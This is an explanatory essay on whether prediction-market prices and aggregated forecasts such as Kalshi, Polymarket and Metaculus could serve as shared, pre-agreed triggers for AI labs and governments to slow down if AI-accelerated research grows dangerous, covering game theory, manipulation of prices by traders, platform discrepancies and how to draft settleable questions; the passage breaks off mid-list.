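# Prediction Markets and Aggregated Forecasts as Shared Triggers for Responding to AI Acceleration

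## Forecasts, markets and triggers: the basics

AI companies use their own systems for a growing share of their research and programming, and better systems may produce their successors sooner. If that loop begins to speed up AI development dangerously, laboratories and governments might want to slow down or tighten safeguards. Any that acts alone risks falling behind its rivals, so each may be willing to act only if the others act at the same time. One proposal is a forecast trigger, a rule agreed beforehand that sets out what each party will do when a public number, such as the market price of a contract on an AI milestone, reaches a certain level.

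The signs of acceleration are ambiguous. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. The laboratories are best placed to measure this, but competition and fear of regulators may make them reluctant to share the figures, leaving outsiders to rely on indirect signals. More data would not necessarily settle the matter, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

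*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which developers race even though they fear a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and defines four "worlds" by the risk of catastrophe and the size of the frontrunner's lead. In one world, the risk is high enough that both states pause voluntarily. In another, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that if it pauses, the other will race on and win. A shared signal is most useful in this second world.

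Estimates of how long a lone pause could last are guesswork. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone and finds that a follower overtakes it about 12 months later. But the model assumes that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, so the result is close to an input. Some groups want a joint pause instead. In July 2026, Semafor reported on a plan from the AI Futures Project, a research group, for the US and China to cooperate on a temporary halt to frontier AI research. Any such plan needs a starting moment that both sides recognise.

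### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Take an invented contract that pays $1 if, by the end of 2027, an independent evaluator finds AI systems doing more than half of the research at a leading laboratory, and pays nothing otherwise. It trades at 40 cents. A buyer gains 60 cents if the event happens and loses 40 cents if it does not, so someone who puts the probability at *p* expects to gain

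0.60*p* − 0.40(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.40 dollars per contract.

A "Yes" contract at 40 cents is worth buying for anyone who thinks the event is more than 40% likely. Anyone who thinks it is less likely can buy the opposite "No" contract for 60 cents. The price changes as new information leads people to switch sides, so readers take 40 cents to mean a probability of roughly 40%. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) likewise describes the price as the participants' collective prediction, and lists past uses in elections, infectious disease and company forecasting.

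Reading a market price as a probability is only approximate, even when the market works well. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 how loose the approximation can be. Suppose all traders have the same budget and each spends all of it on the side that looks profitable. The price then settles at 40 cents when 40% of traders believe the probability is above 40% and the other 60% believe it is below. The average belief could be anywhere from about 16%, if the optimists are just above 40% and the pessimists at zero, to about 64%, if the optimists are certain and the pessimists just below 40%. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders rarely stake everything. Under a standard model of caution about losses (logarithmic utility), the price equals the average belief weighted by each trader's wealth, so richer traders still have more influence than poorer ones. This assumption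 is more realistic than Manski's and is the usual justification for quoting prices as probabilities.

Long waits for settlement also separate prices from probabilities. At 4% interest, a dollar four years away is worth about 85 cents today. If a contract that settles in four years costs 40 cents, "Yes" is worth buying only for someone who puts the probability above 47%, and "No", at 60 cents, only for someone who puts it below 30%. Anyone in between does better to keep the money in the bank, so a price of 40 cents is compatible with a wide range of opinion unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds. Contracts on a catastrophe have a more basic problem, because a winning contract is worth little if nobody is left to pay it or there is nothing to spend the money on. Prices for such events will tend to be low, whatever traders believe.

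A rule based on a market also has to specify which price to use. Before Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, traders could bet on the outcome in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market with eight possible answers. "Yes" on a valuation of $1.50–1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and "No" cost 37.3 cents, so buying both cost $1.056 for a certain payout of $1. Buying "No" at 37.3 cents amounts to selling "Yes" at 62.7 cents, and the headline figure of 65.5% was the midpoint between that selling price and the buying price of 68.3 cents. Elsewhere the same page showed 68%, and a written commentary, possibly a little older, gave 62.8%. These differences would hardly matter to a casual reader, but a rule with a threshold of 65% would be triggered by the first two figures and not by the third.

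Gaps of this size are a symptom of thin trading, which also makes a price cheaper to push around.

### Forecast aggregates

A forecast aggregate is one probability or date computed from many people's or models' forecasts, without trading. Participants state a probability and can revise it as news arrives, and a formula combines the latest answers. The result depends on the formula. Suppose five forecasters give 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 70%. The mean is 29%. The median, the middle answer, is 20%, and it would stay at 20% if the highest forecast rose from 70% to 99%. A third method converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts back, giving about 26%. Some aggregators also give more weight to recent forecasts or to people with good records, and some push the result away from 50%, on the reasoning that each forecaster is too cautious because they have only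 part of the available information.

For questions about dates, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible dates, and the platform combines these forecasts into one curve. In mid-2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a median date of 23 June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system, with the middle half of the combined curve running from 11 November 2026 to March 2032. This implied about a one in four chance that the system would arrive before mid-November 2026. A trigger could use either the median date or the chance of an early arrival, and a government would see the two very differently.

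An aggregated forecast avoids several of the problems of a market price. Forecasters don't have to lock up money for years, and there is no spread between buying and selling prices. But they also don't lose money by being careless or make money by spotting that the number is wrong.

### The platforms and what they ask about AI

Four platforms supply most of the public numbers. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, use real money. Kalshi is a federally regulated exchange in the US and certifies its rule changes to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator. Polymarket sends US traders to a separate site. The legal dispute over the two companies continues despite federal oversight, and The Intercept's *Prediction Markets Have a Lock on the Midterms* (2026) describes both as dodging state regulation. Manifold's markets use play money. Metaculus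 is a polling site where forecasters earn scores and a track record instead of winnings.

| Platform | Stake | Source of the number | Financial oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Real money | Trading | CFTC |
| Polymarket | Real money | Trading | Separate site for US traders |
| Manifold | Play money | Trading | Not a financial exchange |
| Metaculus | Scores and reputation | Combined forecasts | Not a financial exchange |

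Most AI questions on these platforms concern the commercial race. In February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, Kalshi had markets on whether models would pass particular benchmark scores and on which company would have the best coding model at the end of the year, with Anthropic at 44% and OpenAI at 32%. Drew, in The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI*, put the bets on the release date of a single OpenAI model at nearly $10 million. The market on Anthropic's valuation was much smaller, having attracted $319,365 when traders gave the leading range about a two-in-three chance.

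Some questions ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most work, but they often measure something narrower. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a Kalshi market listed by the crypto wallet Solflare, showed a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The market pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is also the source that confirms the outcome. The price is therefore a forecast of an announcement, and OpenAI could build such a system and say nothing, or make the announcement too early. Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* listed a similar Polymarket question at 16% in spring 2026, next to one on whether a moratorium on AI data centres would pass before 2027.

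Metaculus comes closer to what a trigger would need, since it defines its two general-AI milestones by what a system can do. In mid-2026, the median forecast for the harder milestone was February 2033, with about 1,900 people forecasting. Forecasters also gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, but this doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Participation was very uneven, with 468 people answering that question and nine answering one on whether the two top laboratories' annual revenue rate would exceed $1 trillion in 2030. None of the questions on the mid-2026 page covered how much AI was speeding up AI research.

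The gap exists because traders go where results come quickly and there are plenty of other traders. That mostly means sport, which makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues that someone will have to deliberately fund serious markets on AI's economic effects. In *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions*, Webster (2026) announced a regulated market on how AI affects people and businesses, which the publisher PYMNTS launched with the trading company Crypto.com in August. However, job losses and business disruption are still quite different from a loss of control over AI research.

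### Prices in the news and in ChatGPT

Prediction market prices now reach people who have never traded. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) reported Kalshi's first major news deal, which brought its prices to CNN's television, digital and social channels. DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* reports that CNBC and Fox News Media made similar deals, Polymarket signed an exclusive agreement with Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, and Google added data from both platforms to Google Finance.

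*OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes a July 2026 arrangement with Kalshi as OpenAI's first partnership with a regulated betting exchange. Some ChatGPT searches about World Cup matches produced a card with each team's chances and the label "Source: Kalshi". For the semi-final between France and Spain, the card gave France 59% and Spain 41%. Users could not bet through ChatGPT, and the label did not link to Kalshi.

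The feature was narrow and never covered AI milestones. DeFi Rate got the odds when it searched for particular fixtures or match days, but not when it searched for "World Cup winner" or made comparable searches about American baseball and football. OpenAI's help page at the time mentioned only the World Cup. A later version of OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* does not mention Kalshi, so the arrangement may have ended with the tournament.

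ChatGPT's display of Kalshi prices shows how quickly a market price can become everyday information. However, the figures in ChatGPT differed from Kalshi's own by about one percentage point in both football semi-finals, probably because the cards did not update in real time. That gap matters little to football viewers, but two governments that had agreed to act at 40% would need to know which source to use. Wide display also falls short of common knowledge, in which everyone knows the number, knows that the others know it, and so on.

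### Forecast triggers and capability triggers

A forecast trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that a specified response begins when a published forecast passes a set level, called the threshold. A capability trigger is a rule that a response begins when an AI system is shown to have a specified ability. The invented contract illustrates both. Under a capability trigger, two laboratories would tighten their safeguards once the evaluator found AI doing more than half of the research. Under a forecast trigger with a threshold of 40%, they would do so when the contract reached 40 cents, possibly a year or more before any such finding.

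The main attraction of using forecasts as triggers is that they allow an earlier response. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts of bad events instead of waiting for dangerous capabilities to appear in testing or after release. An outside or government agency would build a set of forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster or recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving itself) over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming current and planned research continues. The resulting number would be more like an aggregated forecast than a market price, with models making the forecasts from private information.

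Acting early means sometimes acting on things that never happen. If forecasts are accurate on average, then in about six out of ten cases where a trigger fires at exactly 40%, the event would not have occurred even if no one had responded. A laboratory that had just given up months of work would find that hard to explain to its investors, whereas with a capability trigger it could cite a test result.

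Sarma and colleagues lean towards capability triggers based on observable indicators, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than 50% of AI research. Meeting one of these conditions would prompt planners to revise their assumptions, not start a pause. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around, partly because too few forecasts in the field have been settled to show how far anyone's probabilities can be trusted. This is a serious objection to tying a costly response to a single percentage. But they also report problems with capability tests: leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and test material leaks into training data. Even a good test can come too late to be useful.

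As of December 2026, no laboratory or government is known to have bound itself to act when a market price or aggregated forecast about AI reaches a stated level, though an obscure or private commitment could exist. Abaluck's plan is a proposal, and the media deals only display prices. A company's private expectation about its next models is not a forecast trigger either, even if its safety policy takes that expectation into account, because rivals cannot see the number and have not agreed to act when it changes.

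## Deciding what a shared signal must do

Whether a shared signal helps depends on why the laboratories are racing. It can reassure those that race only because they fear being left behind, but any that would keep racing even after the others slowed down need a different incentive.

### A game with two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first.

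| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B slows. If A slows, it earns 3 if B slows and nothing if B races, so its expected payoff is 3*p*. If A races, it earns 2 if B slows and 1 if B races, so its expected payoff is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Slowing is at least as good for A when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, which means *p* ≥ 1/2. The same calculation applies to B.

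Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. Both slowing and both racing are stable, because neither laboratory would gain by switching alone. Which one occurs depends on what each laboratory expects the other to do. If each puts the chance of the other slowing at 45%, both race and earn 1, while at 55% both slow and earn 3. A public number can move both from racing to slowing at once if each takes it as a reason to think the other is more likely to slow.

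The game changes if the lone racer's payoff is 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the first laboratory to automate its research would take the whole market. Slowing is still worth 3*p*, but racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is higher by 1 whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory would race even if it were certain that its rival was about to slow, so no signal about the rival's intentions helps. A penalty of 2 on a laboratory that races alone would restore the first game. A forecast might also restore it by convincing a laboratory that winning the race would endanger the winner, but a private memo with the same evidence could do that just as well.

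Some cases fall between the two games. If the lone racer earns *T* < 3, a laboratory slows only when *p* ≥ 1/(4 − *T*). It needs 50% confidence when *T* is 2, 67% when *T* is 2.5 and 91% when *T* is 2.9. The reward for racing alone probably grows as AI gets closer to automating its own research, so a signal that would work early may fail later, even if everyone still watches it.

In either game, a laboratory would say that it feared being overtaken, so public statements do not show which game laboratories are in. It is more useful to ask what a laboratory would do if it knew the others had stopped.

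### Why many private warnings fall short

Suppose the safety team at each laboratory privately warns its chief executive that AI research is speeding up dangerously. Each executive thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival has received a similar warning, and a 70% chance that a warned rival would slow. An unwarned rival would race. Each executive therefore puts the chance that the rival slows at 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, just under the 50% that slowing requires in the first game. Both laboratories race, even though both executives are worried and each thinks the other probably is too.

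If the warning appears on a public page that both are known to watch, the first doubt disappears. Each executive now sees a 70% chance that the rival will slow, and both slow. Each can also work out that the other has made the same calculation, which pushes the 70% towards certainty. With private warnings, the same reasoning pushes the 49% towards zero.

The public page has created common knowledge. Michael Chwe, a political scientist, used this idea in *Rational Ritual* (2001) to explain public ceremonies and Super Bowl advertising. Some products, such as a new type of computer, are worth buying only if many other people buy them, so their makers pay extra to advertise during an event that each viewer knows many others are watching. Ten thousand people who received the same message in private letters would not know who else had read it.

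Private assurances between rivals can partly substitute for a shared signal. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 "electronic mail game", two players repeatedly confirm a message over a channel that occasionally loses one. Whoever sent the last confirmation cannot know that it arrived, and in theory this doubt stops both from acting, however many confirmations got through. Real people tend to ignore such remote doubts, so a call between two chief executives would probably achieve more than the theory predicts. Private assurances are harder to arrange among a dozen laboratories and several governments.

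Even when everyone sees the same forecast, they still have to agree on what it means. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth was a focal point only because each person expected the other to think of it. A price that drifts from 31% to 47% over a year has no obvious threshold of this kind, so one laboratory might act at 40% and another at 50%. They need to announce the threshold and the response beforehand. Even then, racing remains a stable outcome for both if neither believes that the other will keep its word.

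### Prices as focal points

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, applies Schelling's idea to prediction markets. The usual view is that events move prices. Nechepurenko argues that a well-known price can also move events, because donors, journalists, traders and officials see it, assume that others see it, and adjust. The paper's feedback condition states when this effect is large enough to matter:

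|∂*O*/∂*p*| × σ(*p*) > δ

Here *p* is the market price, *O* is the outcome, and ∂*O*/∂*p* is how much the outcome changes when the price changes. σ(*p*) is how much the price varies over the period, and δ is the smallest effect worth counting. If people ignore the price, ∂*O*/∂*p* is zero. A forecast trigger is designed to make it large. In that case, *O* could be the speed of AI research over the following year.

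The condition does not fit a trigger well. It is easier to meet when the price is volatile, but a volatile price is a poor basis for a high-stakes decision. It also describes a gradual response, whereas parties to a trigger do nothing until the threshold is reached and then make a large response. Nechepurenko estimates none of the condition's terms and says that doing so would require evidence researchers do not yet have.

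Nechepurenko expects prices to influence people when the number is public and easy to read, the move lasts, and the audience is trying to coordinate under uncertainty and considers the market credible. The effect weakens when prices quickly reverse or another signal dominates the discussion. Nechepurenko also expects professionals and officials to respond much more than ordinary voters, which is encouraging for a trigger aimed at a few dozen decision-makers.

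A price can be a good focal point even if it is a poor forecast. In *How Markets Price Reality*, Goodell Ugalde recalls John Maynard Keynes's observation that speculators try to guess what average opinion will expect average opinion to be. Traders who plan to sell before a contract settles have reason to think this way. The resulting price may be a fair guide to what other people expect, which would help a laboratory judge whether its rival will slow, but a worse guide to whether AI research is accelerating.

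### The Signal Credibility Index

To separate price moves that people will act on from those they will ignore, Nechepurenko proposes a Signal Credibility Index:

SCI = VR(6) × (1 − TS) × (1 − HHI)

The first factor, the variance ratio, measures whether price moves persist. It is the variance of 30-minute price changes divided by six times the variance of five-minute changes. The ratio is about 1 if each move is independent of the last, higher if moves continue in the same direction, and lower if they reverse.

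Two-sidedness (TS) is 1 − |*B* − *S*|/(*B* + *S*), where *B* is the value of trades that buyers started and *S* is the value of trades that sellers started. TS is 1 when *B* and *S* are equal and 0 when one side started all the trades, so the factor 1 − TS is high when traders agree.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by squaring each trader's share of all positions and adding up the results. It is 1 if a single trader holds everything and close to 0 if many traders hold small amounts.

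Nechepurenko scores three shocks from the 2024 US presidential election, using price data from *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026). Tsang and Yang collected 3.65 million Polymarket trades and averaged prices over five-minute intervals. The table covers the contract on a Trump victory.

| Shock | Price before | Furthest point | Four hours later | Highest variance ratio in first hour | SCI |
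|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | 61.0% | 72.1% | 63.0% | 1.28 | 0.15 |
| Attempt on Trump's life | 60.0% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 1.84 | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | 66.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The debate and the assassination attempt each moved the price by about 11 points. Most of the move after the debate disappeared within four hours, but the rise after the assassination attempt lasted. Trading was very heavy after Biden withdrew, but the net price change was small because buyers and sellers disagreed about what his withdrawal meant for Trump. Nechepurenko concludes that only the assassination attempt produced a signal strong enough to coordinate people.

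The scores look more precise than they are. Nechepurenko inferred persistence and two-sidedness from Tsang and Yang's descriptions and assumed the same concentration for all three shocks, since nobody had reported it. The paper does not give the factor values behind each score, so readers cannot reproduce the scores. It puts the variance ratio for Biden's withdrawal at about 1, but Tsang and Yang found that the ratio stayed well below 1 and peaked at 0.49 in the first hour. Using 0.49 and keeping the other factors the same would halve the score to about 0.11, below the debate's. The high score for the assassination attempt is easier to defend, but anyone could have seen from a price chart that the move had lasted.

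The index also scores one-sided trading highly, which is a more serious problem for a trigger because manipulation can produce one-sided trading too. If buyers start $600,000 of $1 million in trades and sellers start $400,000, two-sidedness is 0.8 and the agreement factor is 0.2. If a single buyer starts $950,000 and sellers start only $50,000, the factor rises to 0.9. Traders who correct a manipulated price would lower the score.

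The concentration factor should catch a lone buyer, but only if the buyer uses one account. A trader with 95% of all positions in a single account gives an HHI of about 0.90. Spread equally over 20 accounts, the same holdings give about 0.05. Tsang and Yang could link some Polymarket accounts by tracing transfers between them, though a careful manipulator would avoid such transfers. A manipulator could also buy steadily over several hours, making the price drift and the variance ratio rise.

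One-sided buying can also be honest. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a trader who used several Polymarket accounts in autumn 2024 to build a position on Trump, reportedly worth more than $30 million. The trader said the aim was profit, and won. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that informed trading moves prices more in markets on a single name, such as one company, than in broad markets. Bartlett also found that traders tend to overpay for "Yes" in markets that mostly settle "No". A run of "Yes" purchases on an AI milestone could therefore reflect inside knowledge, manipulation or ordinary over-optimism, and the index would score all three the same.

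### Do public odds change what people do?

Nechepurenko considers finance the best evidence that they do. CME FedWatch, a tool from the exchange operator CME, converts the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities that the US Federal Reserve will change rates. After an unexpectedly high inflation figure in April 2024, the probability of a June rate cut fell from roughly 50% to 19.4% in a day. Another time, weak employment data raised the probability of a half-point cut from 28% to 49%. Traders, firms and journalists used these figures to reprice risk and explain the news.

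This is good evidence that a public probability can become a shared reference point, but weak evidence that the probability itself changed anyone's behaviour. The inflation figure was public too, and traders would have responded to it even if nobody had published a probability. FedWatch also summarises trades people have already made, so some of the behaviour came before the probability.

The Biden withdrawal market is closer to the AI case because it involved a small group of powerful people who each wanted to know what the others would do. On Polymarket, the probability that Biden would leave the race rose from about 19% before the June debate to 33% during it and about 50% the next day. Betting on related contracts approached $80 million by early July, and Biden withdrew on 21 July. A donor who privately thought Biden should withdraw could see from the price that many others expected him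 to. But donors had also watched the debate, read polls and talked to each other. Nechepurenko accepts that the evidence cannot show whether the market hastened the decision.

The episode also counts against the Signal Credibility Index. The debate received the lowest score of the three shocks, yet it is Nechepurenko's main example of a price influencing political elites. This may be partly because the index used the contract on a Trump victory, while donors were asking whether Biden would withdraw, and nobody has scored the contract on his withdrawal.

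Experiments can separate the effect of a number from the effect of the news behind it. In the winter of 2011–12, researchers at Microsoft and Stanford showed 234 Americans randomly chosen poll results for three policies. Raising the stated public support from 20% to 80% increased people's own support by about 8 percentage points on average. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, but was not statistically significant for troop withdrawals from Afghanistan or public financing of elections. People with strong existing views changed their views least. In a working paper, the same researchers also tested the effect of the probability that a policy would pass, and found none.

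That last result gives reason to doubt that a market price will persuade the public, but it matters less for laboratories. The experiment measured whether people adopted a popular opinion, whereas an executive in the first game already wants to slow down and lacks only confidence in the rival. No experiment has tested whether a published AI forecast would give executives that confidence. On more recent elections, Fortune (2026) reports that officials worry large bets could affect fundraising or discourage voting, but it gives no evidence that they have.

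### When platforms disagree

Two laboratories that watch different platforms may not see the same signal. Ng, Peng, Tao and Zhou compared Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and Robinhood in a study of the 2024 election. According to Nechepurenko's summary, the platforms showed different probabilities for the same events over long periods. Polymarket's price tended to move first and Kalshi's to follow, but gaps persisted even between these two heavily traded markets.

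Other estimates of the gaps vary widely, partly because they compare different things:

- *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* finds that Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 59.5% in the last weeks of the campaign, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. The two prices rose and fell closely together.
- Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, examined more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. About 6% appeared on more than one platform, and equivalent markets differed by 2–4% on average after trading costs.
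- Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, report an average gap of 6.2 points across nine platforms. Six of these were bookmakers, whose odds include a profit margin and often went unchanged for hours, so this figure overstates the real disagreement.

A gap of two to four points is more relevant to a trigger based on prediction markets. Nechepurenko also cites Clinton and Huang's finding that on 62 of the last 65 days before the election, the Trump and Harris prices on at least one major platform did not add up to exactly $1. A discrepancy of a single cent would count, so this is less serious than it sounds.

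Normally traders would close such gaps by buying where a contract is cheap and selling where it is expensive. In prediction markets they have to put up money on both platforms and wait for settlement, because a position on one cannot cancel a position on the other. They also risk the two contracts settling differently. Gebele and Matthes cite New York's highest daily temperature, which Kalshi takes from a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket from LaGuardia Airport. Gaps would probably be wider for an AI contract, because the event is vaguer and the wait is longer.

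A small gap between platforms matters only when a price is near the threshold. If the threshold is 40%, the forecast is climbing by one point a month, and Polymarket is 2.4 points above Kalshi, then Polymarket's price would be above the threshold and Kalshi's below it for more than two months. During that time, a laboratory that wanted to keep racing could cite Kalshi in good conscience, and its rival would know this. If each laboratory sees a 60% chance that the other accepts Polymarket's number, and an 80% chance that it would slow if it did, then each sees a 48% chance that the other accepts the number and slows, and both race, as they did after the private warnings.

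Nechepurenko represents the public signal as an average of all platforms' prices, weighted by how much attention each receives. Nobody sees this average, so it cannot serve as a focal point unless someone publishes it. The parties could agree on a formula, such as the median of three named platforms, or choose one platform. Choosing whichever market leads the others does not identify a single platform, because Aktuğ and Torul found that Polymarket led at five-minute intervals and Betfair, a British betting exchange, led at one-hour intervals.

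A single platform can also produce rival numbers. A week before a US strike, Polymarket had 25 open markets on whether it would happen, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). Such contracts combine whether something will happen with when it will happen, so an agreement has to name both the platform and the contract.

### Attention can come before reliability

People may start to rely on a market before it is reliable. Nechepurenko calls this the authority paradox and argues that Polymarket's election market was most influential in June and July 2024, when it was also easiest to move. The evidence on liquidity comes from a companion paper, *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026). It estimates that Kyle's λ, which measures how far a given amount of net buying moves the price, fell from about 0.518 in the market's early months to 0.01 by October. The same order would have moved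 the price roughly fifty times as far in those early months as in October.

The timing does not quite support the paradox. The market opened in January, and Tsang and Yang find that λ was high in the early months, while Nechepurenko puts the peak in influence in June and July. Tsang and Yang's paper on the three shocks finds that λ fell after both the assassination attempt and Biden's withdrawal, so the market was already deepening in July. Nechepurenko's measure of influence is also uncertain, because it is based on media citations with no account of which ones were included or how they were counted. The evidence supports only a weaker claim, that people took the market seriously in the summer and that it had become much harder to move by the autumn.

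That weaker claim is plausible, and data from newer markets are consistent with it. ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* reports that 87% of the markets it examined either had less than $10,000 in bets or depended on very few traders. Of those on Polymarket, 80% had fewer than 100 accounts betting. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* describes how journalists can report a swing in the odds as news and campaigns can show it to donors as proof of momentum. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* finds that the most prominent platform did worst on their measure of accuracy in 2024, though DL News reports that Kalshi rejects their method.

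A contract on AI acceleration could develop the same way. A laboratory's announcement might make it widely known while only a few hundred people were trading it. The parties should therefore test how easily the price moves before they agree to act on it, and keep testing afterwards, because even a well-known platform can host a very thin market.

### A checklist for the signal

- Each party would slow if it were confident that the others would. No forecast can create this condition, so designers should check it first.
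- The agreement names one official number, including the platform, the contract and whether to use the last trade, the midpoint or an average. If it combines several platforms, it also fixes the formula.
- All parties can see the number at the same time, and each has publicly confirmed that it is watching.
- The parties have announced the threshold and the response in advance, so that nobody has to guess what 40% means.
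- The move lasts. The jump on the night of the Biden–Trump debate would have crossed a threshold of 70% and fallen back below it within four hours.
- Pushing the number across the threshold would cost more than any party or trader could gain. Designers should measure this on the contract itself, since the platform's total volume says little about it.
- The number tracks AI acceleration and is more than a guess about what other people will think. Forecasters need to gain or lose something when the event is settled.
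- The number stays informative once people know that a response will follow, and no party believes that a rival controls it.

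## Writing the question and choosing who settles it

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027" but did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score the prediction a year later, and contrasts it with the forecast from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date is 2050. The 23-year gap comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from different meanings of "AGI", but readers cannot tell from the dates alone how much each contributes.

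Benaich grades the report's past predictions. Of the ten from 2025, two came true, three failed and five were partly right. A contract that pays $1 or nothing cannot settle as "partly right", so its author has to decide beforehand which partial successes will count.

### What a question has to fix

Abaluck's plan for using forecasts to regulate AI includes a template for the forecast questions. Abaluck fills it in with a hypothetical disaster involving GPT-7, a future OpenAI model.

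| Part of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Event and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

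A question also needs a source, meaning the publication or person that settles it. In the last row of the example, investigators might argue for years after an epidemic over whether a chatbot had "contributed substantially", but the contract would have to pay out before they agreed.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, give four tests for a workable contract. The first is verifiability. They reject the question "By 2030, will AI have caused Cheerios sales to double?" because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. Abaluck's causal row has the same weakness. Whether official US employment in some occupation will fall below a stated number is verifiable, because the government publishes the figure.

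A source is stable if it will keep publishing the same measure in the same way until the deadline. Government employment statistics probably meet this test, but a figure that one company discloses voluntarily may disappear. Robustness to gaming depends mostly on the size of what is being measured. A trader with a few million dollars could distort the sales of one product but not national employment in a large occupation. Finally, a contract needs attention from traders, because even a perfectly worded question is useless if nobody trades it.

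These tests favour questions that are only distantly related to AI research. Employment statistics are official, stable and hard to manipulate, but AI could speed up research inside a laboratory long before any occupation shrinks. The best evidence of acceleration is in the laboratories' own records, which fail the stability test and may also be open to manipulation.

### A draft question on research acceleration

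Here is an invented question that tries to get closer to the laboratories:

*If no agreed slowdown has begun, will the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed score on a sealed test fall at least tenfold within any 12 months ending by 31 December 2028, at any of four named laboratories, according to a report that a named independent evaluator publishes by 30 June 2029?*

A fall of that size would mean researchers had found much more efficient methods. The question leaves out whether AI made the discoveries, because settling that would require knowing how fast the same people would have worked without it. The parties to a trigger may not need to know, since progress at that speed would probably worry them whether or not AI was responsible.

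The wording looks tight, but a trader with money at stake could still contest several parts of it:

- **The training cost.** A laboratory can train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a large one. If the evaluator counts only the small model's computing power, the cost could fall tenfold without any advance in research. If it counts the large model's as well, it could miss a real advance.
- **The test.** Questions may leak into the training data, or the laboratory may train for that one test. Either would raise the score without making the model better at anything else.
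- **The date.** The evaluator might report in August 2029 that the fall took place in 2028. The event would have met its deadline and the report would have missed its own.
- **The laboratory.** Two of the four could merge, or a fifth could take the lead.
- **Missing evidence.** A laboratory could refuse to let the evaluator in. Settling the contract as "No" would reward secrecy, and settling it as "Yes" would punish a laboratory whose evaluator had simply run out of money. Cancelling the contract and refunding everyone seems fairer, but traders would then be forecasting only the cases in which the laboratories cooperate. Those may well be the cases with the least to hide.

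More drafting can resolve most of these points, but not the last, which requires that someone outside the laboratory be able to see the evidence. An agreement to use this question would therefore have to give the evaluator a right of access.

### How a well-known question aged

Metaculus opened its question on "weakly general" AI in January 2020. It asks when someone will publicly announce a single system that can do all of the following:

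- reliably pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a chatbot contest;
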